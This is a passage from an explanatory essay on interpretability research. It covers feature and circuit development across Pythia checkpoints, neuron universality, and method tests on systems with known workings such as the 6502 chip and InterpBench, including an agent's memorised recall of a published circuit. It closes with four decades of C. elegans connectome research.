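One way to study how features develop is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the finished model and apply it to earlier checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tried this on Pythia-160M, using the weights that turn the model's internal state into predictions, but the SAE failed on the early checkpoints. Training a new SAE for each checkpoint creates the different problem of matching features between SAEs.

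A crosscoder learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once, with separate weights for how strongly each feature appears in each checkpoint. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about a billion parameters each, from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. They estimated how much removing each feature would harm the model's choice of verb form at each checkpoint.

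Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, Pythia-1B's accuracy on this task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90%. A feature for the word ending "-ists" was important at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens but much less so later. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", did not matter at 1 billion tokens but was important at 4 billion. A feature for prepositions had contributed almost nothing earlier but mattered at the end of training. The model kept reorganising how it did the task long after its accuracy had levelled off, which a benchmark alone would not show. These are selected examples, though, and a feature's label depends on someone's reading of the text that activates it most.

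Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that responded to the same text. They found about 50 persistent features in each model and called them the "carrier scaffold". At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of these features were present in the 160-million-parameter model and 59% in the 410-million-parameter model.

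Stecher and colleagues then removed all the persistent features at once. In the smaller model, this raised the prediction error by 0.90 nats (a unit of error). Removing a similar number of broad features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57, and removing narrow features had no measurable effect. In the larger model, the increases were 0.52 for the persistent features, 0.14 for the other broad features and 0.24 for the narrow ones.

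The larger model gives better evidence that persistent features matter more than other broad ones, because the margins of error in the smaller model overlap. The scaffold's early origin follows partly from the definition of a persistent feature, which had to be stable at four or more of the last six checkpoints. This rules out features that formed late, but it does not require them to form as early as step 1,000.

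Patterns found in Pythia may not hold in other model families. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) used a measure based on how interventions on concepts change a model's predictions. This measure rose during training in all three Pythia models, in OLMo and in a French model, but fell in one of two EuroBERT models.

### Do different models share components?

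Researchers call a mechanism universal if it recurs in independently trained models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four senses of the term. Two models may give the same outputs, compute them by the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that do the same job.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the last of these with GPT-2 models that other researchers had trained from five different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the others for the neuron whose activity was most correlated with it over 100 million tokens of text. Some neurons will match fairly well by chance when there are tens of thousands of candidates, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted those correlations. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation was still above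 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the threshold of 0.5. The proportion was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Conditions were favourable, because the models compared had the same design and training data. The threshold is arbitrary, and more neurons would have passed a lower one.

The neurons that did recur were unusually easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found neurons that respond mainly to that letter and to words beginning with it. Other neurons make years less likely as the next token, or change the model's confidence without changing its top prediction. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), compared five models during training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages.

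Two models may share much more than 4% of their features, because a feature is often spread over many neurons. SAEs can look for such features, but two SAEs trained on the same model learn partly different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and found that, for one large SAE configuration on Llama 3 8B, just 30% of features were shared between SAEs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used a stricter matching rule and found that between 1.1% and 3.9% were shared. So even if two models were identical, comparing their SAEs might show only about a third of their features as shared.

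The disagreement seems to matter less for the most important features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that recurred across SAE seeds carried most of the information needed for prediction. The unstable features had little effect individually, but together they reflected recurring structures that each SAE had divided differently. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 were a similar case.

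Such differences between SAEs also cast some doubt on the feature births and deaths that Stecher and colleagues recorded. They trained a separate SAE for each checkpoint, so a feature may sometimes have seemed to disappear because the next SAE divided the same structure differently.

### Do different models share algorithms?

The evidence for shared algorithms is better, though it comes from a few simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues found that the main steps of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in Pythia-160M also appeared in the larger Pythia models they checked, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits differed in some ways; for instance, the one in Pythia-160M did not use duplicate token heads, unlike those in other sizes.

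Copy suppression heads work against the correct name in GPT-2 small but help it in Pythia, because there they lower the score of the repeated name more. Recognising a component's type is therefore not enough to predict its effect in a given model.

The Pythia models have a similar design and were trained on the same text, so they are a fairly easy test of whether algorithms transfer. A distilled model, which developers train to imitate a larger teacher model, differs more from the original in structure. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, with DistilGPT-2, a student model with six.

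DistilGPT-2 chose the right name in only 35.2% of IOI sentences, compared with 94.8% for its teacher, GPT-2. Guessing would give 50%, so DistilGPT-2 tended to favour the repeated name. None of its heads attended selectively to the right name. It did much better on the greater-than task, giving valid years a total probability of 0.750, compared with 0.855 for GPT-2.

Head 4.1 in the student, DistilGPT-2, had nearly the same attention pattern on greater-than sentences as head 9.1 in the teacher, GPT-2, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka concluded that the student had moved the teacher's comparison mechanism to an earlier layer. But DistilGPT-2's developers had initialized it with copies of every other layer of GPT-2. Layer 4 of the student corresponds roughly to layer 9 of the teacher, and both heads are head 1 in their layer, so head 4.1 may have begun as a copy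 of head 9.1. The original study of greater-than also placed the comparison in the MLP layers, not in head 9.1.

Because the student began with copies of half the teacher's layers, the greater-than result is weaker evidence of transfer than a match between independently trained models would be. The copying also makes the loss of IOI more striking, since the student still couldn't do the task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the available layers. This is plausible, but they tested only two circuits in one pair of models. The student was also worse at predicting text in general, so some of its failure on IOI may be unrelated to depth.

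### Do methods transfer?

A tool trained on one network often fails on another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one seed of Pythia-70M to the activations of other seeds. From the third layer onwards, the SAE's reconstructions were less accurate than predicting the average activation every time. According to the paper, this happens because the models represent similar information in coordinate systems rotated relative to each other. One matrix multiplication for each pair of models corrects the rotation.

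The procedures for building such tools have transferred much better. Tigges and colleagues used path patching and the types of heads known from GPT-2 to analyse Pythia, and Bayazit and colleagues applied the same crosscoder procedure to three model families. Researchers who move to a new network therefore rarely need new methods, though they do have to repeat much of the work. A method that runs on a new network and produces plausible features may still be inaccurate there.

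### Other suites

Pythia was not the first suite with several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues describe three others, which the table compares with Pythia and PolyPythias.

| Suite | Sizes | Runs per size | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8, from 70 million to 12 billion | 2, one per dataset | 154 |
| PolyPythias, with the original runs | 5, from 14 million to 410 million | 10 | 154 |
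| MultiBERTs (2022) | 1 | 25 | 28 for five runs, otherwise only the last |
| GPT-2 replications (2021) | 2, 124 million and 355 million | 5 | 600 |
| Llama-2-7B runs (2024) | 1, 7 billion | 10 | 21, unpublished |

MultiBERTs has the most seeds, but its models fill in missing words instead of continuing a text as today's chatbots do. The GPT-2 replications have the most checkpoints, and Gurnee and colleagues used these models to study universal neurons.

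Newer releases mostly offer larger models and longer training. In 2023, the LLM360 project published two 7-billion-parameter models with their training data and checkpoints. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has been more prominent in recent studies of training. Bayazit and colleagues used OLMo-1B to see which features last through long training, because it was trained on 3 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Pythia. They used BLOOM to study how a model comes to represent several languages.

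OLMo also lets researchers follow a model through post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used seven checkpoints of the instruction-following version of OLMo 2 and checkpoints from three successive stages of OLMo 3, along with Pythia and GPT-2.

These suites have not replaced Pythia. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues chose it because no other suite offered checkpoints for so many model sizes, and they left out OLMo because some of its checkpoints were missing. Researchers were still using Pythia in late 2026. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), for example, used 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B to study how a model's internal states change during training. But researchers can now check whether a result is specific to Pythia by testing it on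 OLMo as well.

### A new target or a larger old one

A suite is in one sense a new target, because nobody could learn when name mover heads form, or whether they change places, by studying a finished network for longer. A suite also allows new comparisons without new tools. Tigges and colleagues studied known tasks and types of heads, and learned something new by following them over the course of training.

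The 2,464 networks in Pythia contain far less than 2,464 times as much to discover as one network, because neighbouring checkpoints are very similar. Van der Wal and colleagues found that measures of linguistic information were close to their final values by about step 10,000, and 133 of each model's 154 checkpoints come after that. Late checkpoints are still worth studying, since the effect of term frequency appeared only after step 65,000 and heads changed roles late in training. But most mechanisms found so far formed early, when checkpoints are scarce. For example, name mover heads appeared between about steps 1,000 and 4,000, an interval with only four checkpoints.

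The suite is also of little use for some of the most important questions about current AI. Its largest model has 12 billion parameters, none of its models went through post-training, and extra seeds are available only for models of up to 410 million parameters. Tigges and colleagues point out that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a greater variety of algorithms. If so, the similarity between models' algorithms on simple tasks would overstate how well findings transfer to larger models.

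Small defects also accumulate. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports finding a checkpoint defect in Pythia-1B and no public training logs for the two smallest models.

Model suites probably postpone diminishing returns for research on how networks learn, but they do much less for research on how a particular finished network works. None of the studies above explained a large new share of any model's behaviour. Some of the strongest evidence, including the pronoun experiment and the 45 new runs in PolyPythias, required more training. Pythia's public data and code make such experiments possible, but the experiments create new networks, so they would not count as research confined to existing ones.

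## Tests of the methods on systems whose workings are known

A tool's failure to find anything new in a long-studied network is little evidence that nothing is left to find, unless the tool also works on systems people already understand. Biologists and neuroscientists proposed such tests long before anyone applied them to language models.

### The biologist and the radio

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, imagined biologists studying a radio by their usual methods. They would collect many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles and record which damaged parts went with which faults. Brown (2014) retold the story in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, where the biologists snip one transistor out of each of a hundred radios and, if the radios then buzz, conclude that the transistor is necessary for normal sound. An engineer would trace the components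 and draw a circuit diagram, which is enough to build another radio.

The biologists' conclusion is true, but a list of necessary parts, however long, doesn't explain how a radio turns a signal into sound.

When Lazebnik began studying apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves, researchers were finding new components almost weekly, and he feared they would discover everything before he could set up a laboratory. By 2002 the field was publishing about 10,000 papers a year, and he thought the amount of information had confused and overwhelmed both authors and reviewers. This is one researcher's impression, but it describes a kind of stagnation that counting papers would not reveal.

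### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a real device, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had already removed the casing, photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped the connections of its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this map can run old video games and records the state of every transistor at every moment, which is more complete data than any neuroscientist has about a brain.

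Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" state, then checked whether each game still drew its first image. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, 186 each stopped only one, and the rest made no difference.

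Each of the 186 transistors is part of a simple device, such as an adder, that isn't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The other analyses had similar problems.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type |
| Comparing activity with screen brightness | Some transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
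| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some real influences, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator to the registers (two kinds of storage) | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its read–write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

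Some of these results were partly right. For instance, the grouping separated transistors that store data from others that mostly invert signals. Jonas and Kording could tell which results were meaningful only because they already knew how the chip worked.

An engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers in its arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. At every level, the engineer knows how the outputs depend on the inputs. None of the analyses produced such an account, and collecting more data of the same kind would have helped little.

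Jonas and Kording were testing a naive use of standard methods, and did not claim that the chip was impossible to understand from the outside. They suggested that researchers might have done better by making the chip repeat a single operation, searching for parts they expected from theory, such as adders, or using methods designed to find hierarchies.

### Designed, evolved and trained systems

A small team designed the 6502 microprocessor over a few years, whereas brains evolved and neural networks acquire their weights through training. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, notes that a radio comes with an instruction manual, unlike a cell. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether they form a hierarchy. If there is no hierarchy, it would be unfair to fault a method for not finding one.

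Jonas and Kording agree that generalising from chips to brains requires care. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain, which has hundreds of types of neuron and behaves partly at random. Their argument is good as far as complexity goes, since a simpler, more predictable chip should be easier to analyse.

A more important difference for neural networks is that a processor can run any program. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ because their code differs, so the transistors alone could not have explained either game. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so removing part of a network may affect one behaviour more than others because that part holds something the behaviour depends on. Researchers can also isolate a computation much more easily in a network than in a chip, for example by comparing sentences that differ only in the start year of a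 war. The chip study is therefore a warning about ablation and correlation, but it can't show how well current tools work on networks.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the chip study to question whether examining a processor is the best way to learn what governs behaviour. In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, a reply to Lazebnik's radio essay, Kamoun (2017) argues that biologists can change an organism by editing its genome without understanding it deeply. The same may be true of networks, so control over them could keep improving after progress in explaining them has stalled.

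### Networks with planted mechanisms

Neural networks with known mechanisms make a fairer test. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2. A year later Rohan Gupta and colleagues published InterpBench, a collection of small "semi-synthetic" transformers, each with a specified circuit for its task.

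Networks whose workings are known are simpler than ones that learn from ordinary text. A tool that fails on the simpler networks is therefore probably unreliable, but one that succeeds may still fail on GPT-2.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four circuit-finding programs 30 times on each of 14 tasks and required every circuit found to be the same size as the known one. Ten tasks came from InterpBench, and the other four had published circuits. Three of the published circuits are in GPT-2 small, for indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and acronyms. The fourth is in a four-layer model and completes documentation for computer code.

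On one InterpBench task, circuits from a program called EAP gave the same answer as the full model only 26% of the time on average. Circuits from a refined version, EAP-IG, did so 100% of the time. A researcher who had only EAP might have concluded that this network had no compact mechanism. EAP's circuits scored above 95% on eight of the other nine tasks, so a tool that works well on most networks can still fail badly on a particular one.

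High agreement with the model does not prove that a program has found the planted mechanism. On six InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG returned 30 different circuits that averaged 100% agreement, and at most one of them could be identical to the planted circuit. The others may differ from it only in connections that do nothing, but a score based on answers can't show whether they do. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether circuits behave like the model, not whether those circuits contain its mechanism.

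### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues mainly set out to test faithfulness as a way of choosing between circuits. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. On 100 prompts, they measured faithfulness by how close each circuit's full set of predictions came to the model's. On another 100 prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the model's answer or, for the greater-than task, a correct one. They called a pair misranked if the more faithful circuit did worse on this second measure.

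The error rate depended heavily on what replaced the activations outside the circuit. These are the results for circuits found by the same program:

| Tasks | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four published circuits | 18.0% misranked | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

Choosing at random would misrank about half the pairs, or fewer if some were tied. With zeros, faithfulness was therefore not much better than chance on the published circuits.

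When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the misranking rates for the published circuits ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the program. Most of the mistakes were small, and on average the wrongly preferred circuit scored only one or two percentage points lower than the other circuit in the pair. The researchers ran each prompt with three sets of replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is about three answers out of 300. Many of these pairs were close to ties, and chance probably explains some of the misrankings.

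The failures were larger when Geng and colleagues made their own candidates by swapping some of a known circuit's components for others. With zero ablation, comparisons with the planted circuit on one InterpBench task favored the wrong circuit 72% of the time. In those cases, the favored circuit agreed with the model an average of 61 percentage points less often than the planted one, so near-ties can't explain the errors. Like GPT-2's odd three-edge subnetwork, this result is evidence against zero ablation.

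Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit may therefore score well because it handles the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's normal behaviour less accurately.

To test this, they chose 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored the model's original signals on some of the replaced connections. For 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking on both sets. But they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, which gave them many chances to succeed, and restoring most of the signals makes any circuit more like the full model. The better evidence comes from the 60 pairs for which restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically those leading into a single component.

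A search for circuits could therefore stall because its score led it to reject a better circuit it had already found. Running the same search for longer would not fix that.

### Answers that a language model already knows

Researchers have begun to use AI agents to explain circuits, and one test of an agent is whether it can rediscover a published explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 and tried it on six published circuits. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit. It designed and ran experiments on each component and described the component's function, using about 14 tool calls for each. Another language model, GPT-5, judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

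The agent did fairly well. So did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, giving it only the circuit's name and one example sentence, with no web access. In the reply they print, Claude identified the 2022 paper and put 16 of the 18 heads on their list in the right class, with the right layer and head numbers. It omitted the two negative name movers and added two wrong heads to the duplicate token class. With so many heads to choose from, Claude could not have produced this list by guessing. GPT-5 put only six of the 18 heads in the right class and wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

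Claude's memory of the answer would have been easy to miss, because during the experiments it never mentioned that it recognised the task and mostly described the heads in its own words. It also made mistakes, though it could recite most of the answer when asked directly.

To test how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on the IOI circuit hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the systems used the evidence, but below 70% Claude may have either relied on memory or recognised the pattern through the noise. The test can't show how well Claude would have done on a circuit it had never read about.

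The evidence of detailed recall covers only the IOI circuit. On a task that involved tracking which object is in which box, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it guessed an algorithm much like the published one. So an agent can also score well by informed guessing, especially when researchers have published only a few kinds of circuit.

Published answers can also be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous token head", but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the published answer.

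Bai and colleagues also warn that agents repeating a known study may rely on remembered conclusions. They withheld the original report from the agent that reran each study, but withholding it doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

Each new paper about GPT-2 small may therefore make it a worse test for AI agents, which may have learned the published answers in training. Its circuits are still useful for testing ordinary search programs, which are not trained on the literature, just as InceptionV1's curve detectors helped to test new feature-finding tools. To test agents, researchers could plant new mechanisms in a network and keep the answers private. They could also train the same design from a new random seed, which would probably change which heads do what, though an agent might still guess the general roles.

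Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The published groupings scored only 0.02 to 0.21. Either heads with the same name differ more than expected, or swapping weights is a crude way to compare them.

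## What was learned about C. elegans after its wiring diagram of 1986

In 1986 biologists had a nearly complete list of the connections between the worm's neurons, but they knew the functions of very few of those neurons. They have now studied the same 302 neurons for four decades, several times as long as anyone has studied a single artificial neural network, and their instruments have changed repeatedly.

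### Making the map

*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) presented the work of four people. Sydney Brenner chose the worm and started the project. Nichol Thomson cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick for the electron microscope, and John White and Eileen Southgate traced each neuron from one photograph to the next.

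White had first written software for the tracing. According to Emmons's 2015 commentary on the map, the laboratory's room-sized computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory, and the system never worked well enough. White and Southgate did most of the tracing by hand, writing labels on about 8,000 prints with fine coloured pens.

They then followed every neuron through the prints and listed its synapses. Each synapse should have appeared on two lists, one for each neuron it joined, so they rechecked any that appeared on only one. They also rechecked places where the left and right sides of the worm differed unexpectedly. Years later, biologists made the neurons of living worms glow, compared their shapes with the map, and found a single tracing error.

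White and colleagues assembled the 1986 wiring diagram from overlapping parts of several worms. They had no hermaphrodite for part of the rear half, so they used neurons from a male there. They sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes by shape and connections.

White and colleagues knew that the map left out some of the ways neurons communicate. Some chemical signals act over a considerable distance, so micrographs show no synapse where they are received. The map also lacked the functions of most neurons. Among the neurons that looked like sensors, the researchers were certain only of what the touch receptors detected. They wrote that complete data on connections created "an almost irresistible desire to speculate" about function, but they mostly avoided doing so.

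### The touch circuit

Brenner's group had explained one behaviour before the wiring diagram was published. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985), in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced the worm's escape from a gentle touch through six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons, which control the muscles.

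The touch receptors were easy to spot. They run just under the worm's outer layer and contain unusually large microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells. Three cover the front of the body and make the worm back away when touched, and two cover the back and make it move forward. All five act through command interneurons, which run along the main nerve cord and activate a different set of motor neurons for each direction.

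The worm moves by bending, so the muscles on one side must contract while those opposite relax. The map suggested how this happens, because a motor neuron that excites a muscle also connects to a second neuron, which crosses to the other side of the body and probably inhibits the muscle there.

The map couldn't confirm this inhibition, and the worm was too small for the electrodes of the time. *Ascaris*, a parasite of pigs, is 100 times as long and has clearly corresponding motor neurons, so researchers could test for the inhibition by putting electrodes into those. In *C. elegans* itself, they had to rely on killing cells with a laser.

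Experiments with newer instruments have supported the explanation. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* (2012) describes worms with touch receptors that respond to light. Light on the front receptors made the worms reverse, as a touch would, and silencing the command interneurons weakened the reversal. The silencing also affected several other kinds of neuron, so this test was less precise than the laser.

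The circuit has also helped to explain other behaviours. In *Integration of mechanosensory stimuli in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Wicks and Rankin (1995) started from the circuit to work out how worms react to a tap on their dish, a reaction that changes with experience.

The account of the touch receptors is still partial. The sixth receptor, PVM, responds to touch, but according to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* the worm doesn't need it to escape. Emmons (2024) calculated in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that, weighted by size, 32% of the receptors' output through chemical synapses and 11% of their output through gap junctions, the electrical connections between cells, goes to the command interneurons. Much of the rest goes to little-studied neurons, such as the BDU pair. Receptors from both ends of the body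 connect to BDU, so it probably doesn't signal which way the worm should move.

Touch affects egg-laying as well as escape. Picking a worm up with a wire makes it lay fewer eggs. In *The Caenorhabditis elegans interneuron ALA is (also) a high-threshold mechanosensor*, researchers killed the neuron ALA with a laser, and the effect disappeared. Egg-laying varied widely even in worms that were left alone after the surgery, so the surgery may have caused other damage. But if the result is right, ALA, which biologists had classed as an interneuron, is also a touch sensor.

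### From the laser to recordings of the whole brain

Researchers in the 1990s still worked mainly with lasers and mutant worms, and used them to find out which sensory neurons a worm needs for chemotaxis, its movement towards or away from chemicals. A pair of neurons called AWA detects diacetyl, which smells of butter, and a pair called AWC detects benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds.

Tracking also showed that worms following a smell tend to keep going when conditions improve and turn more often when they get worse, rather than simply steering towards the smell. Emmons notes that this makes a worm's destination predictable but not the moment of any particular turn. An explanation of chemotaxis can therefore be correct and still predict only probabilities.

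Feeding turned out to depend on few neurons. The worm eats with its pharynx, a muscular tube that pumps in bacteria and has its own small nervous system. In 1989 Leon Avery and Robert Horvitz used a laser to kill all the neurons in the pharynx, and the pharynx still pumped. When they spared one neuron, worms could survive and reproduce, although they were starved and grew slowly.

The map had already pointed to a role in egg-laying for HSN, a pair of neurons that connect to the muscles of the vulva and to no other muscles. Later experiments found that HSN also uses serotonin to stimulate an interneuron, which makes the worm move forward in a burst as it begins to lay eggs.

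None of these methods could show when a neuron was active in a normal worm. Electrical recording became possible in the late 1990s but remained difficult because the neurons are small. The big change in the 2000s was calcium imaging. Calcium rises inside an active neuron, so researchers gave worms a gene for a protein whose glow changes with the calcium level. *The Intersection of Aging, Longevity Pathways, and Learning and Memory* also credits microfluidics, chips with tiny channels that let researchers measure a neuron's response to a controlled stimulus.

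Chatzigeorgiou and Schafer (2011), in *Lateral Facilitation between Primary Mechanosensory Neurons Controls Nose Touch Perception*, used imaging to explain a second kind of touch. Certain neurons in the worm's head respond to harsh touch anywhere in the area they cover, but to gentle touch only at the tip of the nose. Each neuron can respond to harsh touch on its own, but its response to gentle touch also requires signals from neighbouring touch receptors, which arrive through gap junctions. Killing the neurons one by one would not easily have shown how they detect gentle touch together.

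At about the same time, researchers learned to control neurons with light. Moseman (2011) reported in *Zapping Worm Brains With Lasers Reveals the Duty of Each Neuron* that a Harvard team could find any chosen neuron in a moving worm and hit it with light within about 20 milliseconds. Earlier laser experiments had killed cells, whereas light could now switch a neuron on or off during a behaviour.

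Imaging and genetics together also revealed a signal that the wiring diagram does not show. Sasakura, Tsukada and colleagues (2013), in *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans*, describe an experiment on forgetting. Worms that spent 90 minutes with diacetyl but no food became less attracted to the chemical. Once back on food, normal worms recovered within four hours, but worms with a mutation in one gene took about 25 hours.

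Imaging showed that the neurons that smell diacetyl, called AWA, still responded weakly in the mutants after four hours. Repairing the gene in AWA had no effect, but repairing it in AWC restored normal forgetting. No known synapse connects AWC to AWA, so AWC probably releases a chemical that speeds up forgetting in AWA. White and colleagues had warned that the wiring diagram would not show long-range signals of this kind.

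By the 2010s, faster microscopes could record calcium signals from much of the worm's brain at once. According to Emmons's 2024 analysis, these recordings showed that the command interneurons are only one part of a movement-control network that extends widely through the nervous system. They also showed that neurons joined by gap junctions have more similar activity than those joined by chemical synapses. Biologists still couldn't reliably predict behaviour from the wiring, a problem that the Royal Society's *Connectome to behaviour* (2018) called "an enduring challenge".

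The wiring diagram suggested which cells to kill, and it revealed the missing link between AWC and AWA. Without it, researchers would have had no reason to look for a signal that travels outside the synapses. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* said that the "connectome by itself has not explained anything", which is fair if taken literally, because researchers still needed a laser to confirm even the touch circuit.

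### Revisions of the map

The 26-year pause in wiring studies, which Emmons attributed to weak computers and the effort of the first map, ended in 2012 with the map of the male tail. Slightly earlier, Varshney, Chen and colleagues had published corrections to the hermaphrodite's map in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011). They pointed out a major gap in the connections along the ventral cord, the nerve cord on the worm's underside, which earlier attempts to complete the map had filled by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the others. They added new tracings and checked that every connection appeared in the records of both neurons it joined. They still had to use the male for part of the body, and they thought that many gap junctions were missing because these are hard to see in micrographs.

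In 2019 Steven Cook and colleagues published wiring diagrams of the whole body for both adult sexes, including the connections to muscles and other organs. They estimated the strength of each connection by counting how many slices its synapses extended across. Emmons used their data in 2024 and found that, excluding the pharynx, 54% of synapses lie outside the nerve ring, which biologists had always treated as the worm's brain. Many of these synapses belong to a group of interneurons in the ventral cord that can reach 98% of the nervous system in two steps through chemical synapses. Emmons suggests that this group is a previously unrecognised centre for processing information.

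Nobody has yet tested that suggestion experimentally. Part of the pattern could also be an error, because the tail seems to have suspiciously many gap junctions. But Emmons gives good reasons to trust them, including that the same connections appear in different animals and on both sides of the body.

In 2021, Daniel Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages. The general layout stayed the same from birth to adulthood, but many connections changed as the worms grew, and each brain had some that the others lacked. The worm's wiring is therefore less fixed than it seemed in 1986, when White and colleagues compared the nerve rings of an adult and an older larva and found few significant differences.

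### What biologists still don't know

Emmons (2024) gives probably the best measure of coverage. The worm has 46 classes of interneuron, and the functions of 26 of them (57%) remain largely unknown, which leaves 20 with at least a partly known function. If all 20 had been worked out in the 38 years since the map, the pace would be about one every two years, and the other 26 would take roughly another 50 years. The actual pace was slower, because research on the touch circuit had already covered several of the 20 before 1986.

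A neuron can also count as having a known function when much about it is still unknown, as the touch receptors' other connections show. Another measure is whether anyone has observed a neuron doing what it is thought to do. *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli* (2019) lists 45 neurons in the hermaphrodite that probably sense touch or other mechanical forces, but researchers had recorded such responses with calcium imaging in only about a third of them.

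Some circuits are better known than others, apparently mainly because there are good behavioural tests for them. Researchers can easily put a drop of scent on one side of a dish and count the worms that crawl towards it. They can also see whether worms gather in groups, so they know a fair amount about the circuits for smell and social behaviour. They know much less about the circuits for sensors that face into the worm's body cavity. Conditions there are harder to change, and it isn't obvious how the worm should respond.

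The interneurons RMG and RIG both collect signals from many sensory neurons and pass them on widely. RMG helps control whether worms gather in groups, and researchers have studied it in detail. RIG has a similar pattern of connections, but according to Emmons (2024), nobody had yet studied it and it had no documented function. The wiring diagram shows both neurons equally well, and the same lasers and calcium indicators would work on either.

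The dense wiring of C. elegans makes its nervous system harder to understand. Most interneurons have about as many outgoing connections as incoming ones, rather than gathering many signals and reducing them to a few commands, so the wiring alone gives little hint of what a signal is for. Gap junctions add to the problem because micrographs don't show which way the signal flows.

Killing a neuron may also produce no visible effect. Avery and Horvitz suggested that a worm can do without most of its nervous system in the laboratory, where it has plenty of food and no predators. But the lack of an effect can be misleading. In the embryo, for example, the neuron AVG lays down the path that the rest of the ventral cord follows, yet a test on adults would suggest that it does nothing, because killing it has little or no effect on how a hermaphrodite behaves.

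### Bursts of discovery

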